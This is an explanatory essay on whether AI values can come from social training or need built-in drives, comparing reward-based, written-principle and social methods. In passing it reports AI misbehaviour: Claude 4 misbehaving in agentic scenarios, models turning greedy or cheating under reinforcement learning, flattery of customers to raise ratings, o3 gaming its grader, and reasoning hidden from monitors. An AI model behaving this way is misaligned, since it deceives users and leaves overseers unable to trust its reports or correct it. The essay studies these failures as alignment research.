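Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that a good upbringing would not be enough to make an AI kind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which starts out random, and a part that follows logic specified by our genes. The second part supplies innate drives, such as an aversion to pain, and Byrnes compares these to the reward function in reinforcement learning. Some of the drives are social and lead to compassion, friendship and norm-following, but also to spite.

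On this view, children learn from experience whom to care about and how to show it, but the caring depends on drives they were born with. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who have capable minds but no inherent motive for compassion. An AI could be the same, and would be easier to build that way, because nobody yet knows how to write compassion into its code. For the same reason, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving human family would make it safe. Experience matters a great deal for an AI that has social instincts, but it can't replace them.

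If Byrnes is right, a designer who chooses an agent's companions but leaves its reward selfish is working on the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues' apple-picking experiments fit this, since putting cooperative agents together had no effect until the agents also had reward networks that could evolve. But Byrnes's argument is about what one individual can learn in a lifetime. Evolution produced our social drives, partly through group living. A training process that selects reward functions as well as behaviour might produce similar drives, although it could also produce spite.

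The best reply to Byrnes is that a language model, unlike a newborn, has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text by people who had these drives, so it can write as a kind person would or as a cruel one would. Later training has to strengthen one of these characters, which is much easier than creating concern for others from nothing. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training hadn't covered situations where it acts on its own, so it fell back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. In one of their scenarios, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training it on better stories changed its behavior, so at least for language models, upbringing in the form of text does affect conduct.

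The reply is strong for a model that has just learned from text, but weaker after long reinforcement learning. A person who has learned to be kind still has the drives that made kindness rewarding, whereas a model that copied kind behaviour from text may have no such drives to renew it. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, human-like habits didn't stop models from becoming greedy when they learned from their own scores. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they tested this in environments meant to reduce harm, where the reward favoured the same good conduct. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. So Byrnes's argument applies more strongly to language models as more of their training consists of reinforcement learning on tasks with goals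 other than good conduct.

### What the designer gains and gives up

| Method | Who decides the content of the value | How precisely it can target people | Noticing and correcting failures | Widest transfer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The designer, through the weights | Exactly, where people have a score | Easy to check where all scores are known | Mostly new partners in the same game |
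| Moral reward | The designer, through a formula | As precisely as the formula can identify them | Testers can compare conduct with the formula | Four other simple games |
| Reasons and stories | Whoever writes the principles, and the model that writes the examples | In plain words, including people outside the conversation | Audits can find failures, and new examples can correct them | From giving advice to acting alone |
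| Social training | The designer only indirectly, through the world and the partners | Only through who is in training and what they can do | Testers need new partners and a separate standard | New partners and new layouts |

The main advantage of training values through social interaction is that nobody has to write them down, which helps most with local customs. It helps less with the basic skill of avoiding exploitation, because Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward also lets a model defect against defectors and takes one line to write.

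A designer who uses social training gives up a good deal of control over whom the agent cares about. With shared reward, a designer could give a person's score any weight, but people don't have scores outside a game. A company might use customers' satisfaction ratings instead, but an agent could raise those by flattering customers. Written principles can mention a person who isn't part of the conversation, such as a tenant whose landlord is asking the AI for help, and explain why that person matters. Social training protects the tenant only if agents regularly meet people in that position and do worse when they harm them.

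A written standard also makes failures easier to recognise. Tennant and colleagues calculated *moral regret*, the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the model earned, which revealed the utilitarian model's mistake. After social training, testers have no such measure, and it is hard, as Ngo pointed out, to judge whether taking a rival's virtual food is harmless.

Failures are becoming easier to correct once people can measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours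 each. These results weaken Lindsey's pessimism somewhat, but nobody can run the same search on a tendency to exploit people who can't retaliate until someone builds a reliable test for it. Tests that rely on reading a model's reasoning may also miss more in future because, as Lindsey notes, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

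### Using both

Direct methods need varied cases, and social settings can supply them. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their safety training, the model improved faster on the test scenarios by a small but significant margin, even though the tools were no use for the tasks. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that most tests of alignment stay close to the training data, while going from chatbot to running the world would be a much larger change. Games with other agents could take training further from ordinary chat, for example with a partner that lies, one that depends on the agent for everything, or a rival that offers a deal at a customer's expense.

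Tennant and colleagues tried a small version of this by adding the deontological penalty to the model's own payoffs. Defecting against a partner that keeps cooperating earns 4 points, but the penalty of 3 reduces this to 1, while cooperating earns 3. The resulting models pursued their own score within the rule. They cooperated about half the time overall but avoided defecting against a cooperator.

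A larger version could apply one such rule to a pool of partners, some able to retaliate and some not. If the penalty is the same for both kinds, the agent gains nothing by identifying weak partners. The designer could also train the agent on explanations of why the rule holds, and reserve a few kinds of partner for the final test. *Pedagogical Games* is the closest existing experiment, since it combined moral rewards with a choice of games and found that the choice affected how far the value spread.

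This would still leave an agent that works out what the grader rewards and does that, as the late version of o3 did. The penalty also has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. In a rich world with many other agents, the designer may not know how large that gain can get, especially if the others reward the agent for joining them.
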